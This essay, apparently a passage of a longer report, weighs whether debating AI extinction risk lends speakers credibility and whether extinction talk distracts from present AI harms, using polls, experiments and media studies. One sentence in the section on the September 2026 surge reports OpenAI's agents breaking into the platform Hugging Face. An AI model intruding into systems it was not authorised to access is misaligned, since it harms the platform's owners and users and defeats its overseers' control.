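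The organiser, unlike the scientist, can cancel the programme. In five of the six experiments, people usually ended with a lower intention to act than they started with, even when an advocate had answered. So answering reduced the damage but often left the audience worse off than if it had heard nothing. Schmid and Betsch conclude that if an advocate's refusal would lead to cancellation, cancellation would be the better outcome. They also accept that a scientist may reasonably stay away if the format isn't serious or if she would be in danger.

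This advice suggests that Nye should have declined to debate Ham and that Hotez should have agreed to debate Kennedy, the opposite of what each did. Ham's debate drew its large audience because Nye took part, so a refusal might well have ended the event or made it much smaller. Kennedy had already been on Rogan's show and could return without Hotez, so Hotez had a better reason than Nye to accept. But he also had a good reason to decline, because a contest with a million-dollar purse hardly looked like a serious discussion. He offered to talk to Rogan alone, which would have let him answer Kennedy's claims in front of the same listeners without giving Kennedy the shared stage that Gould warned about.

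The experiments do not settle whether a place on the stage makes a denier more credible. Every participant encountered a denier, and the researchers did not vary who had invited him or how prestigious the programme was. They measured people's views of vaccines and climate action, so the damage could have come entirely from the denier's arguments. They also measured only intentions, immediately after the discussion, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted or changed what people did. By appearing with a denier, a scientist might improve the audience's beliefs that evening but still help the denier get invitations for years.

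The results are also hard to apply to AI, because there is no settled answer for an advocate to defend. Technique rebuttal would be especially risky. A sceptic who wants proof of the danger before accepting any precautions and a risk proponent who wants proof that AI could never cause extinction are both asking for something nobody can provide about a system that doesn't exist yet. Either could accuse the other of an impossible expectation, with some justification. Telling an audience that a speaker is using a trick helps them in a debate about vaccines, but in one about AI extinction it might lead them to dismiss a view that many experts hold.

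### Who has standing to gain

If Levy is right, an invitation should matter most when the audience knows little else about a speaker. Suppose a host invites competent people four times as often as incompetent ones. A listener who is 20 percent confident that an unknown speaker is competent should become 50 percent confident on learning of the invitation. A listener who is 95 percent confident in a famous scientist should rise only to about 99 percent. If the host instead chooses people for being entertaining, and is equally likely to invite competent and incompetent people, the invitation should not change either listener's confidence.

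Bengio and LeCun, with their Turing Awards, had little credibility to gain from the stage in Toronto, much like the famous scientist in this example. Mitchell and Tegmark had more to gain, although both were established researchers. A speaker the audience has never heard of has the most to gain, especially against a famous opponent. The host's choice of him can make him more credible, and so can the opponent's agreement to appear, which is why creationists wanted to debate Gould.

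A famous speaker can still make a view more credible. Some people in the hall may have known that Bengio was a leading scientist without knowing that he feared extinction from AI. Learning this would give them a reason to take the risk more seriously, and learning that LeCun considered it negligible would give them a reason to take it less seriously. But they would be responding to the two men's beliefs, which they could also have learned from newspaper interviews, so a critic can't attribute all of the effect to the speakers' place on the stage.

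An organiser worried about giving speakers standing should therefore scrutinise the least-known speaker on each side most closely. Replacing LeCun with an obscure sceptic, or Bengio with a commentator who makes his living from warnings, would lend more new credibility than inviting the two laureates did.

### A warning that spread without a host

The largest recent rise in attention to AI extinction began with Jacob Coxon's resignation post on X, not with an invitation to speak. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views by 10 September 2026. Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as fantasy until then. National Public Radio's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) also reported a surge of fear that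 week.

Levy's theory does not explain Coxon's reach very well. Anyone can post on X, just as anyone can climb on a soapbox. But Coxon had worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and was giving up a job, which gave people other reasons to believe him. Well-known researchers then supported him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's support added authority, but he had worried about AI for years, so it did not reflect an independent change of mind.

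Lazarsfeld and Merton's account fits better, because the attention Coxon had already received seems to have brought him more. Broadcasters interviewed him after millions of people had read his post, and the interviews gave him the kind of platform that Levy describes.

Events had also prepared the audience. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) suggests that earlier warnings had failed to catch on. He thinks the public became more receptive during 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and after breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The heads of leading AI companies then drew more attention to the risk by calling for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Their article was written for the Center for AI Safety, which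 campaigns on the risk and wants attention to rise, but Newton and Brumfiel describe the same surge.

Polls from the following weeks found widespread concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. At the end of the month, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, 64 percent said that AI was developing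 too fast, in a poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

In April 2023, two months before the Munk Debate, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent gave one of the two most concerned answers. In November, five months after the debate, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43 percent gave one of those answers. The difference is small enough that it could be mostly chance. A single debate would be unlikely to change a national poll anyway, but these results don't support the idea that debates created the public's fear.

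YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov may have interviewed these people before Coxon resigned, in which case his post cannot explain the rise among liberals. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). Such a wide gap would be surprising if platforms made a view more credible to everyone. People seem to take account of who is giving the warning and which politicians dismiss it.

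Comparing the 73 percent with YouGov's earlier figures would exaggerate the change, because the questions differ. It is easier to be concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows how much the choice of answers can matter. When Pew offered people a middle option between concern and excitement about AI, 37 percent took it. The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked a broader question in March and September 2026, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March. The surge that month may therefore have made extinction a more common topic without much changing people's general opinion of AI.

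The Politico survey also found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, while 26 percent saw the warnings as marketing. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Evidently, many people thought the leaders were sincere about this danger but still did not trust them in general. A place on the stage might likewise make a speaker better known without making them more trusted.

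No published experiment appears to measure whether taking part in a debate on AI raises the standing of a speaker or a view. The Munk Debate's votes recorded which side the audience favoured, so they could not separate the effect of good arguments from that of the event's prestige. A suitable experiment would show people the same recorded argument and randomly tell some that the speaker had uploaded it himself, others that a respected organisation had invited him to lecture, and others that it had invited him to a debate. A fourth group could learn that a host had withdrawn his invitation, which would test the reply that Levy conceded. The researchers would then ask how competent the speaker seemed and whether his view deserved a hearing, and repeat the test with famous and unknown speakers on both sides.

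## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Millions of people read Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. Some may have read it instead of reports about biased or intrusive AI. Others may have looked up those reports because the warning made them worry about AI. Marcus complained that month that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made matters worse. People on both sides of this argument have made confident claims, usually without data.

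The distraction claim is true only if attention is scarce, talk of extinction uses some of it, and present harms get less as a result. The last condition is the hardest to show. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles on AI last year, 40 of them about present harms and 5 about extinction. This year it publishes 200, with 60 about present harms and 30 about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, but readers got 20 more articles about them, and the extra coverage of extinction may have replaced articles on subjects other than AI. A critic could still be right if the newspaper would have published 80 articles on present harms without the talk of extinction. Showing this requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which most of the available evidence doesn't include.

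The answer may also be different for individuals, for news and political agendas, and for funding and regulation. A person can worry about both dangers at once, but a minister who has time for only one meeting has to choose between them.

### What the argument assumes about companies and legislators

Critics say that talk of extinction affects investment, executives' influence, companies' messages and legislation. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it draws attention from present harms.

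Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, so their rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other. AI executives were also prominent in the debate, but they had power and money before anyone asked them about extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries, by contrast, usually played down the dangers of their products.

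Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

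They also reject the assumption that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might find this useless. They call the claim "largely unsupported".

This is a good answer to critics who treat distraction as obvious, but it is weaker evidence that distraction doesn't happen. A few well-chosen examples can't show what most companies or legislatures do. Legislators had also already spent months on the bill by the time Newsom vetoed it, which was Alex Hanna's complaint.

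### What people worry about

The evidence about individuals is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

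The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and the fourth saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style or political slant would not affect the results.

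Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

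The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
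| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

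The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If this had distracted them from present harms, the seven results for immediate harm should have been negative. Six were positive, including the only one that was clearly statistically significant. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the usual threshold. It deserves more attention than its size suggests because the question measured how serious present harms seem, and Kayser-Bril argues that an enormous future danger makes documented problems look small. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any effect on those participants was probably small.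 But they were all American, while half of those in the second experiment were British, so the third experiment can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

The impact question may also be a crude measure. In the third experiment, participants rated existential and immediate risks as having about the same impact, even though they were supposed to assume that each had happened. Almost anyone who thought carefully about human extinction would consider it more significant than misinformation.

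A larger limitation is that participants did not have to choose between risks. Somebody who had just read about extinction could rate both it and biased algorithms 10, but an editor can't put every story on the front page. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings. Participants answered straight after reading five headlines, so the results don't show what years of such headlines would do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

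### When people have to choose

A later study of campaign messages did force people to choose. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to find out which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They showed each participant four at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, then repeated this 15 times with different sets.

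Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. If people so clearly favor other themes over extinction when they have to choose, extinction is unlikely to distract them from job losses or children's safety.

But the results do not favour present harms in general. Messages about inequality and mental health were also among those that people more often rejected. Inequality is close to what AI ethics critics care about most, so these critics may struggle to hold public attention even if nobody mentions extinction. Wording can matter a lot with only three messages per theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist explains much of the low score for mental health. The survey also took place almost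 a year before Coxon's resignation, and extinction messages might do better now.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could create public demand for laws that also reduce that risk. An organisation that follows their advice would move attention from extinction to present harms, the reverse of the shift described in the distraction claim. An ethics critic might welcome the attention but worry that campaigners would choose laws mainly for their effect on extinction risk.

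People's behaviour outside surveys gives some further evidence. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction. He looked at evidence from policy, internet searches, social media followers, funding, and the parallel with environmentalism, and considered each kind weak on its own.

Grunewald compared Google searches before, during and after the spring of 2023, when AI extinction first became prominent in the news. Searches for leading AI ethics critics, their organisations and topics such as algorithmic bias stayed about the same or rose. He also estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI,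 rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by about the same amount, but this means little, since most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The estimates depend on his assumption that no other event affected both sets of searches, which he accepts is probably false.

Ethics critics also kept gaining followers on Twitter, and seemed to gain them faster. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all had sudden increases during or soon after the surge of interest in extinction. Journalists who report a frightening claim often look for someone to dispute it, so the warnings may have given these critics a larger audience.

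In later data from Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Center for AI Safety's statement and the UK summit in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People may have used other words to look up the same subjects, but the figures suggest that until then the public had little curiosity about extinction, and that a present harm did more to interest people in regulation.

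### What the news covers

The agenda-setting version of the distraction claim is harder to test in a survey. Agenda-setting researchers argue that the news influences which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) cite Swedish research that found subjects came to seem more important to the public over time when they got more coverage. If stories about extinction replaced stories about bias on the front pages for several years, people might gradually care less about bias, even though five headlines have no such effect.

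So far, present harms have had much more coverage than extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

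| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. In a test sample, GPT-4o also put about one in seven effects into a plainly wrong category. These problems make small differences unreliable, but they could hardly explain a gap between 50 and 7 percent.

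The argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is stronger for the environmental harm of data centres than for job losses, since almost four times as many articles mentioned extinction as environmental harm. Right-wing outlets mentioned extinction most often, in 9.1 percent of their articles, but the environment in only 0.7 percent. In left-wing outlets, the figures were 6.8 and 2.4 percent. This pattern would fit a trade-off between the two topics, but right-wing editors may simply be less interested in environmental stories of any kind.

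An outlet's politics also affects which present harms it reports. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that discrimination and toxic content featured in 36 percent of the relevant articles in right-wing American outlets and 25 percent in left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition system wrongly identified her. If right-wing outlets replaced some of their coverage of extinction with more stories about Gemini's pictures, critics who want more reporting on harms like biased lending and mistaken arrests would gain little.

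These figures describe shares over a whole period, so they can't show whether coverage of extinction replaced coverage of other harms. Studies of change over time suggest that coverage of AI's dangers grew overall. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT's release to 44.8 percent afterwards. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones, and such vague warnings may do little for the victims of any particular harm.

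Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces that were mainly about AI, published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They judged that 31 made a short-term risk part of their main argument, 11 a long-term or existential risk, and 32 neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased much more. No politician or computer scientist wrote a piece about long-term risk. The sample is small, and opinion pieces may differ from ordinary news.

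Two of these pieces suggest how talk of extinction can increase attention to present harms. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published another, whose title translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, later helped conduct the study and left the coding of her own article to a colleague. Her article made the distraction claim, but it also drew attention to present harms in a newspaper that had just covered extinction.

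None of these researchers estimated how much coverage present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are still relatively few large studies of how people discuss AI, partly because AI has had wide public attention for only a few years.

### Summits and the gap in visibility

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms fits some governments' agendas better than it fits newspapers. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative on AI, prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. They say this creates a "visibility gap" between those risks and what AI already does to people.

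To show what governments were overlooking, one team reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society or the natural world. These include discriminatory output, privacy and copyright violations, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented these harms. But the team excluded non-academic sources, so the review does not measure how often governments discussed each category, or whether they had discussed it more before extinction became prominent. The team also describes research on present harms as large and growing, which suggests that researchers had not lost interest and that any gap lies between them and governments.

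The programme of the UK summit supports their complaint. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. A summit has limited time, so a session on one subject prevents a session on another, even if people can worry about both. The organisers said they did not want to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought that national governments and existing international processes could deal with them better. This answer is fair only if ministers give those processes comparable time.

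The summit did not set the agenda for the whole British state. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. This warning does not show that anyone had been distracted.

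Grunewald draws a parallel with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets most of the attention at international meetings. A specialist he cites does not think climate change has been a distraction, because rich countries took it up after getting air pollution under control and poorer countries never forgot about air pollution. Grunewald points out that deaths from air pollution could have fallen even if climate change had taken attention from it, so the parallel does little to settle whether talk of extinction draws attention from AI's present harms.

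### Laws and money

United States policy still addressed present harms after extinction became news. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The order's protections against present harms later ended because the government changed and President Trump rescinded it.

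Members of Congress also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes between June and November 2023. These bills are weaker evidence, because introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

Narayanan, who has long been sceptical of extinction claims, once accepted the argument that they distract from present harms, but changed his mind after watching what happened to policy. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in April 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had abandoned the argument more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the groups that influence policy had been distracted. Since Biden's order, he said, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His judgement carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position,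 but it was only an impression, and he could not know what ethics campaigners would have achieved on their own.

There is less evidence about funding. Grunewald found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of work on AI ethics, made major grants in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. In November that year, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the risk of extinction was in the news. There appears to be no later count of grants or followers to show whether the pattern lasted.

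*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that many ethics researchers believe people worried about extinction have been better at attracting money, recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential positions, while some of those worried about extinction deny that there is an imbalance. Even a large imbalance would not prove that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because a donor who gives out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention and never considered work on bias. Students may be a better test than donors, since a programmer who spends her career on one problem can't also spend it on the other.

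### What would test the claim

| Level | What the evidence supports | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual concern | Contradicts the claim for brief exposure to headlines; years of exposure untested | Surveys that follow the same people for years, record the news they see and make them divide a fixed budget |
| News | Present harms get far more coverage; displacement untested | Counts of articles by subject before and after a sudden rise in talk of extinction |
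| Political agendas | The UK summit fits the claim; wider effect untested | Hours of hearings and meetings on each subject over several years |
| Regulation | American policy in 2023 and 2024 gives little support to the claim | Records of why legislators dropped or delayed particular proposals |
| Funding | Grants in 2023 do not suggest a loss; later effects untested | Grants and jobs by subject, with what each donor and employee had worked on before |

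The surge of attention to extinction in September 2026 offers an unusually good chance to test whether it reduces news coverage of present harms. Coxon's post drew attention suddenly, and his resignation was not a report about bias or surveillance. Researchers could compare how much newspapers wrote about present harms in the months before and after the post, and check whether that coverage fell most at the newspapers that gave him the most space. They would have to allow for other AI news that month, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

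Debate organisers could run a smaller test themselves by asking the audience, before and after a debate on extinction, to divide 100 points of government attention among extinction, biased algorithms, surveillance, job losses and problems unrelated to AI. If people moved points from biased algorithms to extinction, the ethics critics would have evidence for their complaint. If the points came from outside AI, or if biased algorithms gained points too, the debate would have made the audience more concerned about AI without drawing attention from present harms.
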